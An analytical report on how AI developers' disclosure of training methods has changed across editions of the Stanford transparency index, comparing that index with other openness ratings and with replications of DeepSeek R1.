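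The six companies with scores in all three editions averaged seven points more in 2025 than in 2023, even though the questions had become harder in some respects. AI21 and Amazon, which scored 25 and 12 in 2023, account for all of that gain. The average for the other four fell from 44.5 in 2023 to 38.3 in 2025. Meta and OpenAI fell from first and second of the six in 2023 to last and second to last in 2025.

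Some of these losses do not concern training. Wan and colleagues break down the changes for the four companies whose scores moved the most. Meta lost eight points in the upstream domain, 13 in the model domain and eight in the downstream domain, so most of its fall did not concern data, compute or methods. Mistral lost all 15 of its upstream points. IBM gained 12 upstream points, but most of Writer's gain was downstream.

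Companies also became less willing to take part, and this decline doesn't depend on any change in the indicators. At least 11 of the companies that wrote reports in 2024 got the same request in 2025, and only seven agreed.

### Conflicting figures in the 2025 paper

Some passages in the December 2025 paper by Wan and colleagues conflict with the scores above. They give Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in one place, but 46 and 31 elsewhere. They also write that Meta's score fell by 23 points from 2024 to 2025, but it fell by 29 points over that period and by 23 since 2023.

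The published scores of the 13 companies add up to 529, which gives the stated average of 40.69. The lower figures for Anthropic and Meta would give an average of 40.23, so the published scores of 46 and 31 are the ones to use.

The lower figures may be left over from an earlier round of scoring. That would also explain why the paper contains two sets of averages for developers of open-weight models. In one passage, IBM and AI21 average 81 and Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta average 30. In another, the averages are 82.5 and 25.3. The published scores average 80.5 and 29.7, so the first pair is right.

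### The questions that stayed the same

Nine indicators have kept the same wording since 2023. Wan and colleagues use examples from these nine to discuss how companies' answers have changed, but they don't list all nine or give a combined score for them.

Readers can identify some of the unchanged indicators from AI21's reports, where the index team prints its questions and notes beside the company's answers. The upstream indicators for compute hardware, model stages and model objectives have the same wording in Stanford CRFM's *AI21 Labs* (2024) and *AI21 Transparency Report* (2025). The team changed the others that look similar. The figure for data size must now exclude data the company acquired but didn't use. For duration, a company must now give chip-hours as well as calendar time. Compute usage has become two indicators.

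Of the nine companies in both editions, only AI21, IBM and Writer earned the 2025 point for disclosing the type and number of chips. About half of all 13 companies disclosed their training stages and objectives. Wan and colleagues describe this as a decrease from earlier editions and name Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI as examples. So disclosure still declined somewhat when the questions are held constant, including at three of the most prominent developers. But this evidence comes from three questions, and a company can answer two of them in very general terms.

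AI21 earned all three points in both years, but a steady score doesn't guarantee up-to-date information. AI21 described the training objectives of Jamba 1.6, its 2025 flagship, in almost the same words it had used for Jurassic-2: next-word prediction, then instruction tuning, then reinforcement learning with a reward model (a second model that grades answers). But AI21 also says, in its answer on basic model properties, that it aligned Jamba with direct preference optimization (DPO), which learns directly from pairs of better and worse answers and needs no separate reward model. The description of training objectives earned the point even though it may not fit the new model.

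### Upstream scores in each edition

| Edition | Upstream indicators | Mean upstream points | Share of available points | Mean total score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 32 | 7.2 | 22.5% | 37 |
| 2024 | 32 | about 14.7 | 46% | 58 |
| 2025 | 34 | 9.2 | 27% | 41 |

The total and the upstream share both rose sharply in 2024, then fell sharply in 2025 to four or five points above their 2023 levels. The fall in the total is measured from 2024 and the rise in the upstream share from 2023, so the two findings are consistent.

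Scores fell most in the upstream domain between 2024 and 2025. Companies' share of the available points dropped by about two-fifths there, from 46% to 27%. It dropped by about a quarter in the other two domains, from 61% to 46% in the model domain and from 65% to 49% in the downstream domain. Changes in companies, questions and reporting affect all three figures. The effect of reporting is probably largest upstream, where outsiders have the most trouble finding information for themselves.

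IBM and Writer earned nearly half of the 119 upstream points that the 13 companies received in 2025. IBM earned all 34 available points, and Writer's published results imply that it earned between 23 and 25. The other 11 companies averaged about 5.5 points, or 16% of those available, well below the 2023 average of 22.5%.

That comparison is unfair to 2025, however, because a few open developers also raised the 2023 average. BLOOMZ and Stable Diffusion 2 received 37 of the 72 upstream points awarded that year. The other eight companies averaged 4.4 of 32 points (14%). The median score rose from 3.5 of 32 points (11%) in 2023 to 6 of 34 (18%) in 2025, which also suggests a small improvement.

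A difference of two percentage points, or even seven, is too small to show progress when so many of the questions are new. Five of the 11 companies left after removing IBM and Writer also wrote their own reports in 2025, which no company did in 2023. These figures show at most that a typical company disclosed very little about building its model in both 2023 and 2025. Disclosure was higher in the 2024 edition, partly because it covered only companies that had agreed to write a report.

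An average is also a poor guide to what the public as a whole can learn, because a builder needs only one good answer to each question. At least one company earned the point on 82 of the 100 indicators in 2023 and on 96 in 2024. In 2025, IBM alone earned 95, including every upstream point. By this measure, the range of topics on which at least one company discloses something has grown since 2023 and shrank little, if at all, in 2025. But IBM's disclosures mainly concern small models, such as its 8-billion-parameter Granite, and may not answer the same questions for much larger models.

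### What companies stopped disclosing

The clearest evidence of growing secrecy comes from companies that once answered a question and no longer do. Wan and colleagues give several examples.

| Company | Earlier disclosure | 2025 disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| AI21 Labs | 1.2 trillion training tokens; 6 × 10²³ FLOP; energy use and carbon emissions | None of these |
| OpenAI | Microsoft Azure as compute provider | None |
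| Meta | Training stages and objectives; instructions for creating data; 16,000 A100 chips | Type of chip and GPU-hours, but not the number of chips |
| Mistral | Open weights for Mistral 7B | Closed weights for Mistral Medium 3 |

AI21's withdrawal has a practical cost. At about six operations per token for each parameter, its 2024 figures imply a model of roughly 83 billion parameters:

6 × 10²³ FLOP ÷ (6 × 1.2 × 10¹² tokens) ≈ 8.3 × 10¹⁰ parameters

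AI21 disclosed that Jamba 1.6 Large uses 94 billion of its 398 billion parameters for each token, but it didn't disclose the number of training tokens or the amount of training compute. Outsiders can't work out either figure from the parameter counts alone, so they don't know how much data or compute a similar model would need.

AI21 may not have meant to hide all of this. When asked for the size of its training data, it gave the size of the model, possibly because it misread the question. For energy and carbon, it reused a paragraph about its cloud providers' sustainability programs from its 2024 answer to a different question. But for compute and the length of the training run, it wrote only "Not Disclosed".

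AI21 became more open in other ways. It named the models that generated its synthetic data, gave the pay range of its data annotators and released Jamba's weights, which it had not done for Jurassic-2. Outside teams can now inspect and adapt AI21's flagship model, though they know less about the resources used to build it.

Model builders lose almost nothing when OpenAI stops naming its cloud provider, because the name doesn't explain how to train a model. The omission matters more for accountability, since the provider may hold the energy and water figures that OpenAI doesn't publish. OpenAI also lost its points for stages and objectives, but builders lose little practical knowledge there, because OpenAI had earned those points for GPT-4 with only a general outline.

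Mistral's switch to a closed flagship is a loss for anyone who wanted to study or adapt the model, but it was not a general trend among the nine companies. IBM and AI21 had closed flagships in 2024 and open ones in 2025, so the number of open flagships in the group rose from two to three. Mistral 7B also remains available to anyone who has downloaded it. Mistral's loss of all 15 upstream points is harder to interpret. Mistral wrote its own report in 2024, while the Index team had to rely on public sources in 2025, and some of the missing points may reflect that difference.

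Meta is the strongest case because it wrote its own report both times and the questions about stages, objectives and hardware didn't change. It also no longer discloses its annotation instructions, which could be especially useful to another developer. Wan and colleagues note that Meta published a technical report for Llama 2 but none for Llama 4.

These examples are better evidence of growing secrecy than the average score because each compares a company with itself on the same topic, so they can't result from a secretive company joining the index or a difficult question being added. But Wan and colleagues selected the examples and don't count how many disclosures the nine companies withdrew or added. The examples therefore show that some companies became more secretive about particular aspects of training, but not that the industry as a whole did.

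A company can also disclose less than before without losing a point. In 2024 AI21 reported training Jurassic-2 on 768 Nvidia A100 chips and 2,048 Google TPU v4 chips. In 2025 it reported using about 1,500 processors for Jamba, roughly 60% from Nvidia and 40% from Google, but didn't say how many of the Nvidia chips were A100s and how many were the faster H100s. It earned the point both times, but an outsider can no longer calculate the cluster's total computing power with any confidence.

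Information a company has already published remains available after a withdrawal. AI21's figures for Jurassic-2 are still in its 2024 report, and Meta's technical report still explains how it trained Llama 2. But outsiders lack an equivalent account of the newer models. The Llama 2 report doesn't cover how Meta distilled Llama 4 Maverick from the larger Behemoth, for example.

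## Whether the scores match what outsiders can learn to build

A company's total score is a poor guide to how much a model builder can learn from that company. DeepSeek scored 32 in 2025, behind OpenAI with 35 and Anthropic with 46. Yet DeepSeek published a method for training reasoning models that other teams were using within weeks, while OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed very little about how they trained theirs.

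Measuring missing knowledge would require knowing how useful each piece of information is for building a model, whether the company has disclosed it, and how much of it outsiders already know from other sources. The index team records only whether the company has disclosed it.

### A formula for missing knowledge

The three facts combine into a simple formula, which is not part of the index:

missing knowledge = sum, over all items, of v × (1 − d) × (1 − k)

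Here v is an item's value to a competent team that wants to build a comparable model. d is 1 if the company has disclosed the item and 0 if it hasn't, and k is the share of the item, from 0 to 1, that outsiders already know by other means. An item adds nothing to the sum if it is useless to such a team, if the company has disclosed it, or if outsiders already know all of it.

A company's index score is the sum of d over the 100 indicators. It measures missing knowledge imperfectly because the items differ in value and outsiders can learn some of them in other ways. If neither were true, missing knowledge would equal v × (100 − score).

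The example below uses two invented companies and invented values.

| Item | v | k | Company A | Company B | Missing from A | Missing from B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon emissions | 0 | 0 | Disclosed | Secret | 0 | 0 |
| Compute provider | 0 | 0 | Disclosed | Secret | 0 | 0 |
| Number of training tokens | 2 | 0.5 | Disclosed | Secret | 0 | 1 |
| Data filtering method | 4 | 0.75 | Disclosed | Secret | 0 | 1 |
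| Reward design for reinforcement learning | 10 | 0.1 | Secret | Disclosed | 9 | 0 |
| Total | | | 4 points | 1 point | 9 | 2 |

Company A scores four times as many points as Company B and withholds more than four times as much useful knowledge. If B's reward design also worked for most of what A does, k for A's design would rise from 0.1 to 0.8, and A's missing knowledge would fall from 9 to 2. A would have disclosed nothing new, so its score would stay the same.

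The formula simplifies a good deal. It adds up the items' values as if they were independent, but training code is worth little without data to train on. The values also depend on the builder, since a team planning a small model needs different information from one planning a very large one. If several companies kept the same secret, adding up their results would count it more than once. The formula also misses any knowledge that no indicator covers. Nobody has measured v or k for the 100 indicators, so it can't yet produce a real score, but it helps explain why real companies' scores can mislead.

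### IBM's perfect upstream score

IBM earned all 34 upstream points for Granite 3.3, a model with 8 billion parameters, so d is 1 for every item. Five of those points involved no technique, because IBM earned them by stating that it had used no customer data and no new human-generated data.

Outsiders already knew some of the techniques. IBM describes its filter for documents with too many bullet points, ellipses or symbols as "Gopher-based". DeepMind had published the same thresholds in its 2021 paper on Gopher, a language model. Builders could still learn from IBM's answer that the company continued to find these rules useful.

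Other answers follow from one another. At about six operations per parameter per token, IBM's 8 billion parameters and 12 trillion tokens imply the compute:

6 × 8 × 10⁹ × 12 × 10¹² ≈ 5.8 × 10²³ FLOP

IBM itself reports compute of 5.66 × 10²³ for Granite 3.0 8B, the earlier version. Once a company has disclosed the size of its model and its data, k for the final run's compute is close to 1, but the index still gives a separate point for disclosing that compute.

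IBM's explanation of how it calculated that figure may be more useful than the figure itself. IBM measured 6.8 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per chip-hour, about 19% of an H100's peak and well below the usual 30 to 40%. A newcomer that planned for 40% and got IBM's rate would need about twice as many chip-hours as it had budgeted. Knowing IBM's rate could prevent that mistake, but the index doesn't require this measurement.

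Stanford HAI describes IBM as the only company to give outsiders enough detail to replicate its training data, but outsiders could not rebuild the datasets that IBM created internally and has not released.

The more important limit is the model's size. IBM estimated that an 8-billion-parameter Granite 3 model cost $10 million. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI models, estimates that xAI's Grok 3 took 4.6 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train, about 800 times as much as Granite 3.0 8B. A team could learn from IBM most of what it needs to build a small business model, but much less about how to keep a run stable across a far larger cluster or which small-scale results still hold with hundreds of times more compute. IBM may not be withholding that knowledge, because the model it described didn't require it.

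### DeepSeek's low score and its published method

According to Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek earned 11 of the 34 upstream points for its flagship, R1. About two-thirds of the points it missed were in the model and downstream domains. It did much better on the 13 indicators classified earlier as mainly about building a model.

| Company | Official total (100) | Upstream (34) | Building knowledge (13) |
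|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | 95 | 34 | 13 |
| Anthropic | 46 | 3 | 3 at most |
| OpenAI | 35 | 3 at most | 3 at most |
| DeepSeek | 32 | 11 | 9 |

R1 is a reasoning model, which works through a problem in a long chain of intermediate steps before it answers. DeepSeek built it from DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model it had pretrained on 14.8 trillion tokens. The passages that Stanford CRFM quotes describe the process in enough detail to follow:

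1. DeepSeek's researchers collected thousands of long worked solutions and fine-tuned the base model on them. This gave the next stage a stable start and made the model's reasoning easier to read.
2. They applied reinforcement learning to reasoning problems until the model had nearly stopped improving.
3. They had this model generate many answers, kept the good ones, and added examples of writing and factual questions from an earlier model.
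4. They went back to the original base model and fine-tuned it on the new collection, about 800,000 examples.
5. They ran a second round of reinforcement learning on prompts of every kind.

Another team might take months to decide to go back to the base model, as DeepSeek did in the fourth step. DeepSeek also disclosed that it had first trained a model, R1-Zero, by reinforcement learning alone, without the worked solutions. Builders could see from this that the worked solutions were helpful but not essential.

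Training R1-Zero and R1 and generating training examples took about 147,000 chip-hours, compared with 2.79 million for the underlying V3 model. The method that other developers most wanted to copy therefore accounted for about 5% of the total, so the compute behind an item is a poor guide to its value to a builder.

Like Meta, DeepSeek published chip-hours (2.9 million) rather than FLOP and earned no point for the compute used in its final training run, though the index team noted in the same entry that outsiders could estimate the figure. DeepSeek used H800 chips, which have about the same peak speed as H100s for this kind of work. At 30 to 40% of that speed, the chip-hours come to 3 to 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Here d is 0 and k is nearly 1, so outsiders are missing almost nothing.

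The lack of information about DeepSeek's data is a larger gap. DeepSeek names no public datasets, doesn't explain how it built its filters, and released no training code that met the index's standard. It says it increased the share of mathematics and programming in V3's data, but doesn't give the new share. It also acknowledges that the web pages in that data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, from which V3 may have learned indirectly. Another team couldn't tell how much those pages contributed to R1's abilities, or whether a new crawl of the web would contain similar material.

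### What others had to supply to rebuild R1

In January 2025, days after DeepSeek released R1, Hugging Face, which hosts open models and datasets, launched Open-R1 to recreate the data and code that DeepSeek had withheld. The team wrote its own training programs. To create the data, it had R1 solve a large collection of mathematics problems and kept the solutions that passed automatic checks. A 7-billion-parameter model trained on such solutions performed about as well as the same-size model that DeepSeek had trained on R1's outputs.

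This attempt succeeded partly because DeepSeek had released R1's weights, so the Hugging Face team could use the model to produce a substitute for the missing data. Nobody could have done that from the paper alone. The upstream score doesn't reflect this source of training knowledge, because the index counts open weights in the model domain.

In *DAPO* (2025), Qiying Yu and colleagues at ByteDance and Tsinghua University tested DeepSeek's written account by applying reinforcement learning directly to Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from Alibaba, as DeepSeek had reported doing in the R1 paper. DeepSeek's version had scored 47% on AIME 2024, a difficult mathematics competition, but the group's first attempt with DeepSeek's published algorithm scored 30%. They suspected that the R1 paper had left out critical details.

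They had to find their own fixes. They loosened a limit that had kept the model from trying unusual words, and they skipped problems that the model always or never solved, because it can't learn from those. They also changed how much long answers counted in each update and penalized overlong answers more gradually. They prepared about 17,000 problems whose answers a program could easily grade. Their final model scored 50% with half as many training steps as DeepSeek's.

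The gap between 30% and 47% roughly measures what this team could not get from the paper. DeepSeek had published the central idea, the algorithm and the order of the stages. That showed others where to look, and skilled engineers worked out the rest in about two months. Less experienced teams might have needed much longer, and neither project rebuilt the full R1, which has 671 billion parameters. ByteDance and Tsinghua then published their fixes, which raised k for everyone else without changing DeepSeek's score.

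OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024 without explaining in any detail how to train one. Four months later, DeepSeek published a working method with R1. OpenAI may use a different or better method, but its competitors could now build a reasoning model without knowing it.

### The largest models and the least disclosure

Wan and colleagues used Epoch AI's estimates to find that companies disclose least about the most compute-intensive models. The comparison below covers the seven companies for which rough figures are available. The first four figures are Epoch AI's estimates, and the other three come from the companies' own disclosures. Google's and OpenAI's upstream scores are ranges because Wan and colleagues publish companies' results only for the larger subdomains.

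| Company and model | Training compute (FLOP) | Upstream points (34) | Compute points (9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| xAI, Grok 3 | 4.6 × 10²⁶ | 1 | 1 |
| Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | 1.5 × 10²⁶ | 3 | 0 |
| OpenAI, o3 | Over 10²⁵ | 1–3 | 0 |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 Pro | Over 10²⁵ | 8–10 | 1 |
| DeepSeek, R1 | 3–4 × 10²⁴ | 11 | 4 |
| Meta, Llama 4 Maverick | 2–3 × 10²⁴ | 7 | 2 |
| IBM, Granite 3.0 8B | 5.7 × 10²³ | 34 | 9 |

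The four companies with models above 10²⁵ FLOP earned at most one compute point each, and the other three earned at least two. If compute and disclosure were unrelated, the chance of this split would be 1 in 35, since there are 35 ways to divide seven companies into groups of four and three. The pattern is weaker across the whole upstream domain because Google scored higher than Meta. The rank correlation between compute and upstream points is about −0.7 when the four largest models are counted as tied, where −1 would mean that companies with more compute always disclosed less.

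Seven companies are too few to establish a general rule, and they aren't a random sample. The figures for IBM, DeepSeek and Meta exist because those companies disclosed enough to calculate them, so a secretive company with a small model would probably be missing from the table. Midjourney may be one such company, since it earned no upstream points and Epoch AI found no image-generation model that it believed had passed 10²⁵ FLOP. Including Midjourney would eliminate the clean split. The table also can't show that large training runs cause secrecy, because the companies with the most compute also have the most commercially valuable models and face different legal risks.

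The estimates show that outsiders can learn some of what these companies don't disclose. The index gave xAI no point for disclosing its compute, but Epoch AI estimated Grok 3's compute from the training time, the available hardware, and statements by xAI and its founder, Elon Musk. Epoch AI rates that estimate as high-precision. Anthropic earned no point for cost, but it said that Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the predecessor of Claude 4, had cost "a few tens of millions of dollars" to train. Epoch AI used those comments to estimate that model's compute at between 1.1 × 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ FLOP.

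When Epoch AI lacks such clues, it sometimes estimates the compute used to train a standard language model from the model's test results. When its researchers tried this on models whose compute they knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average. That is accurate enough to compare the scale of two companies' training runs, but a builder also needs to know how to use the compute, which test results don't show.

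### How much secret techniques might be worth

The most direct evidence on the value of companies' secrets comes from a study of performance rather than disclosure. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, analyzed 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They wanted to know how much of the difference in test scores came from compute and how much from techniques that belonged to particular developers. Their equation can be written as:

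ln(y ÷ (1 − y)) = constant + scale effect + period effect + developer effect + remainder

Here y is a model's score on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. The scale effect depends on training compute. The period effect covers field-wide improvements, and the developer effect covers how much better one company's models perform than others of the same scale and period. The remainder is specific to a single model.

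Mertens and colleagues attribute 80 to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. If they are right, OpenAI, Anthropic and their closest rivals lead mostly because they can afford larger training runs. Hardware and money aren't practical training knowledge, so a company with a very low upstream score could be withholding techniques that are less valuable than its success suggests.

Undisclosed training knowledge matters more for smaller models. Across the samples, developer effects explain between 14% and 34% of the variation in model scores. Microsoft's models made the best use of compute, performing as well as models from small developers that had used about 60 times as much. By the study's equation, that advantage would raise a score of 50% to about 80% with no extra compute. DeepSeek's advantage was only 2.3-fold. Microsoft, which had the largest estimated advantage, has no 2025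 index score because it declined to take part.

The developer effect includes good datasets and the use of stronger models as teachers as well as secret knowledge, and a company may have published some of what makes it efficient. Mertens and colleagues also found large differences within companies. After accounting for compute, developer and period, models near the top of the range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom. The index can't capture these differences because it scores only one flagship model per company.

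The figure for the best models probably understates know-how, because a company needs skill to use a lot of compute. Very large runs that engineers can't keep stable never appear in the data, and when a run succeeds, the result is counted as an effect of scale. The calculation also relies on parameter and token counts, which OpenAI and Anthropic don't disclose for their leading models, so the counts for those models must be estimates. The data end before the release of o3 and Claude 4, when reinforcement learning was becoming a larger part of training.

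### What the companies' reasons reveal

Anthropic's refusals to disclose information are not much help in judging how valuable that information is, because companies may also hide things that aren't valuable. Anthropic gave the same stock sentence about proprietary information for 27 indicators, half of the 54 points it missed. The sentence is easy to repeat, and using it so widely doesn't reveal which items the company would most hate a competitor to see. Amazon gave no reason for its refusals in the examples that Wan and colleagues quote.

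Google's answers are more useful because it gave different reasons for different topics, and only some of those reasons were about protecting its techniques. For compute and architecture, it mentioned trade secrets and reverse engineering. For training data, it cited the risk of poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful material where a developer is likely to collect it. It said the total cost was confidential business information and that environmental figures lacked a standard method.

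Google's worry about combining figures is sound arithmetic. Anyone with the FLOP count and the number of parameters can find the amount of data:

tokens ≈ FLOP ÷ (6 × parameters)

The result would show how much data Google considers worthwhile for a model of a given size. But competitors already have several other examples. Counting only the parameters that each token uses, IBM used about 1,500 tokens per parameter, Meta about 1,300 for Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek about 400 for V3. Google's ratio would still be valuable because Gemini 2.5 Pro is probably a much larger training project, but it wouldn't reveal what was in the data or how Google chose it. Google's refusal to disclose the figure is good evidence that Google values it, but weaker evidence that outsiders would gain much from it.

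Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their data, while heavy spending on infrastructure leads them to treat compute as a competitive advantage. The indicators on which a company scores zero help to separate these explanations. A company worried only about copyright would avoid naming its sources but could safely publish its chip count. DeepSeek fits this description, since it disclosed its hardware, training time and stages but named no public or licensed sources. It might have made the same disclosures if it considered its data more valuable than its methods, so they don't prove that legal caution was the reason.

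Copyright can't explain why OpenAI and Anthropic earned no compute points, because no one can tell from a FLOP count whose books a company used. It also doesn't explain well why companies keep quiet about licensed data, which they have permission to use. IBM named four suppliers, including the engineering society IEEE, and was the only company to earn the point for licensed data. The others more likely kept quiet because of confidential contracts or competition.

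Lack of effort explains some zeros too, but probably not most of Anthropic's. Anthropic responded at length to the report the index team prepared and earned 26 of the 36 downstream points. Wan and colleagues gave it full marks for its policies on acceptable use and on model behavior. Because Anthropic answered so many questions about use and so few about training, it most likely chose to keep its training private. Midjourney disclosed little about anything, so its zeros could reflect either a deliberate policy or indifference.

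Shared pressures can't be the whole explanation. Wan and colleagues report that AI21 Labs earned 92% of the points for Data Acquisition and xAI earned none. For Compute, Writer earned all of the points, while OpenAI and Anthropic earned none. All of these companies compete for customers and could face copyright claims. They may differ in how much they have to lose, but they also differ in how much they care about being open, and a zero doesn't show which difference is responsible.

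### What the zeros are good for

The index can still show where undisclosed knowledge is likely to be. An item that a company has fully disclosed adds nothing to the missing total, however valuable it is, so a search for missing knowledge can start with the items that scored zero. But an item that was scored generously may hide a gap, and the index leaves out some of the most useful knowledge.

The zeros are most informative when every leading developer has the same ones. Data Properties, Compute and Model Information together contain 18 indicators, and Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI earned three of the 72 points available to them. Google and xAI each earned one for naming themselves as their compute provider, and Anthropic earned one for disclosing which models Claude 4 was derived from. None of the four earned a point for disclosing the size of its data, the mix of subjects, the model's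 architecture or the number of chips.

Outsiders can already estimate some of what companies don't disclose, such as the compute used to train Grok 3. They have much less evidence about the mix of subjects in the training data or the details of the architecture. A closed model's answers reveal little about either, and IBM's disclosures concern a model hundreds of times smaller. Zero scores in these two areas are the most likely to reflect real gaps in public knowledge.

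Measuring those gaps would take experiments like the one at ByteDance and Tsinghua, where Yu and colleagues added their fixes one at a time and recorded the score after each. Skipping problems that were too easy or too hard raised the score by eight percentage points, and changing the weight given to long answers raised it by one. Those figures are rough measurements of v for two details that no indicator covers.

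## What other openness ratings and disclosure laws reveal about training

Several other groups rate AI models mainly by what their developers have released, such as weights, data and code. These ratings come closer than the Stanford index to measuring practical training knowledge, and IBM does far worse on at least one of them than on the Stanford index. The ratings also cover the fully open research projects that the 2025 index leaves out. The European Union and California have begun to require public summaries of training data, but these summaries will probably help copyright holders more than engineers.

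### Three ratings of released material

*The Model Openness Framework* (2024), published by the Linux Foundation, sorts models into three classes. Each class requires the developer to release a fixed set of components under open licenses.

| Class | Required components |
|---|---|
| III, Open Model | Architecture, final parameters, technical report, evaluation results, model card, data card |
| II, Open Tooling | All of Class III, plus code for training, running and evaluating the model, evaluation data, and supporting libraries |
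| I, Open Science | All of Class II, plus a research paper, the datasets, the data-processing code and intermediate checkpoints |

Model cards and data cards are standard documents that describe a model and its data. Intermediate checkpoints are copies of the model that the developer saved during training. According to *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models* (2024), the developer also supplies an inventory file listing each component and its license. Developers therefore classify their own models first, and outsiders can then compare this inventory with the released files.

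*The Model Openness Framework* describes its classes as "more meaningful than a calculated index". In an index, points in one area can make up for gaps in another. The classes avoid this, because a developer that withholds its training code stays in Class III however good its usage policy is. But the classes are coarse. DeepSeek's detailed account of how it trained R1 counts as a technical report, and so would a much thinner paper. The framework has still gained some official standing. *AI Systems as Digital Public Goods* (2026) recommends it as a common vocabulary and notes that the OECD uses it as a reference.

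Academics at Radboud University in the Netherlands run the European Open Source AI Index with help from community contributors. They worry that companies will call their models open to benefit from the EU AI Act's lighter rules for open-source systems, a practice they call open-washing. *Rethinking open source generative AI* (Liesenfeld and Dingemanse, 2024) used 14 dimensions of openness, and the August 2026 version of the index has 12. Five cover the availability of training code and of the data and weights for both the base and finished models. Six cover documentation, including papers, model cards and datasheets (detailed descriptions of datasets), and the last covers licenses. Reviewers rate each item as open, partly open or closed, and anyone can suggest a correction.

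Artificial Analysis (2025), a company that benchmarks AI models, introduced its Openness Index eight days before the latest edition of Stanford's index came out. Its staff score each model from 0 to 3 on six components, based on what the developer has made public.

| Component | What earns all three points |
|---|---|
| Access to the weights | Anyone can download them |
| License for the weights | No meaningful limits on use |
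| Access to the data | Full disclosure of all the training data |
| License for the data | No meaningful limits on use |
| Technical disclosure | Full details of optimization, training settings and reinforcement learning algorithms |
| Training code | A complete pipeline that companies may also use |

The two data components are averages of separate scores for pretraining and post-training. The company converts the total to a scale of 100:

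score = 100 × points ÷ 18

Half of the 18 points are for data access, technical disclosure and code, which could directly help someone build a model. Only 13 of Stanford's 100 indicators are mainly about building a model, by the classification given earlier. The technical disclosure scale also gives more points for more useful detail. A developer gets one point for describing the architecture, two for a general account of the method or some of the settings, and three for full details. Disclosing the learning-rate schedule, which no Stanford indicator covers, would help a developer earn all three points.

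The other half of the score covers licensing and access to the finished model. A developer that releases its weights under a permissive license gets six points, or 33 on a 100-point scale, even if it explains nothing about training. License restrictions matter to businesses, but engineers can learn from a paper or a dataset description whatever its license.

None of the three ratings has a separate item for training logs, the day-to-day records of what went wrong in a run and how engineers fixed it, so Meta's frank account of rescuing its OPT training run earns the model little credit. In August 2026, OPT ranked 95th of the 123 models on the European list.

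### Where the ratings agree and clash

The Radboud team doesn't print scores next to its list, but the order appears to run from most to least open, because the European Open Source AI Index (2025) mentions a "second-place spot" in a post about a new model. Models a few places apart may be tied, so only large differences in position are informative.

| Model | Stanford index, 2025 (100) | European list, August 2026 (123 models) | Artificial Analysis |
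|---|---|---|---|
| IBM Granite | 95 | 71st | Not in the top 15 |
| OpenAI o3 | 35 | Not listed | 6 of 100 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 32 | 66th | For V3.2: 0 of 3 for data access, 2 of 3 for technical disclosure |
| Alibaba Qwen | 26 | 118th | For Qwen 3: 1 of 3 for technical disclosure |
| OLMo 3 | Not scored | 4th | 89 of 100 |

DeepSeek gets higher openness ratings than Alibaba. On the Stanford index, Wan and colleagues gave the two companies the same score on 88 of the 100 indicators. DeepSeek earned nine of the other 12 points and Alibaba earned three. Alibaba's points were for a versioning protocol and for protections offered to outside developers and businesses, and none concerns training. Artificial Analysis gives Alibaba's Qwen 3 credit for describing its architecture, and gives DeepSeek's V3.2 an extra point for explaining some of its method.

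The two scores for o3 are consistent on training, even though they look contradictory. The 6 from Artificial Analysis means that OpenAI earned one of 18 points, which closed models get if customers can use them through an API (a connection for other software) that hides some of the generated tokens. Nearly all of OpenAI's 35 Stanford points came from evaluations, policies and other disclosures that Artificial Analysis doesn't count. Readers can correctly infer from the 6 that OpenAI hasn't explained how it trained o3, but they could easily misread the 35.

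The Stanford and European ratings conflict on IBM's Granite. It leads the Stanford index by 23 points and scores 63 points higher than DeepSeek there, but it ranks five places below DeepSeek R1 on the European list. According to the European Open Source AI Index's *Granite* entry, the reviewers found no training code and no datasheet, and the data is a mix of available and internal datasets.

Part of the difference arises because Stanford scored Granite 3.3, while the European entry covers Granite 4.0, whose research paper was still forthcoming in spring 2026. IBM's answers to the Stanford team also draw on several releases, with compute figures for Granite 3.0, a speed test of Granite 3.1 and architecture files for both generations. Artificial Analysis' *Openness Index Methodology* has a stricter rule for updated models. Its staff count only what the developer has said about that release,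 including any statement that earlier details still apply.

The version doesn't explain the disagreement over code, however. IBM gave the Stanford team a link to an open-source version of its pretraining program and listed it beside the architecture files for both Granite 3 and Granite 4. The program is in a separate repository from the models, so the European reviewers may have overlooked it. Or they may have decided it fell short, because their standard requires comprehensive code for data processing, training and tuning. Stanford's looser rule accepts code that differs from what the company used internally.

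Reviewers for the European Open Source AI Index have missed public material before. Their December 2025 entry for *DeepSeek R1* reports no peer-reviewed paper, although *Nature* had published one on the model that September. Ratings of released material depend on reviewers finding it. The reports that companies prepare for Stanford's index help with this, because a company can point the scorers to the right file.

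The ratings also differ on IBM's data. IBM doesn't release its training data to the public, but it earned Stanford's point for external data access because an outside auditor, Schellman, had seen the data while certifying the company. IBM can't reach Class I of the Model Openness Framework without releasing the data. It would probably get only one of Artificial Analysis' three points for access to pretraining data, because the second requires releasing more than a trillion tokens.

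That low mark would understate what IBM has published. Its GneissWeb recipe shows others how to filter a large web crawl, which may be more useful to a builder than a large dataset with no explanation. Blankvoort (2026), in *Assessing data transparency*, a guide to the European index, makes a similar distinction between four kinds of disclosure:

- A list of data sources mainly helps people assess rights.
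- The exact mixture of data mainly helps with theoretical evaluation.
- The filtering method mainly helps people replicate the data.
- The full dataset mainly helps open-source development.

The Radboud team accepts any one of the four as satisfactory, so two models can get the same mark for data even if one developer has explained its filters and the other has only named its sources. Even ratings of released material depend partly on written descriptions and on how much detail the reviewers require.

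The ratings of DeepSeek agree on the details more than their totals suggest. The European reviewers found open weights, a fairly detailed description of the architecture and a paper on training techniques, but no training code and almost nothing about the data. Artificial Analysis gives V3.2 two of the three points for technical disclosure and none for data. These results match what teams found when they tried to rebuild R1. Readers can see this pattern in the component scores from Artificial Analysis, but not in Stanford's total of 32.

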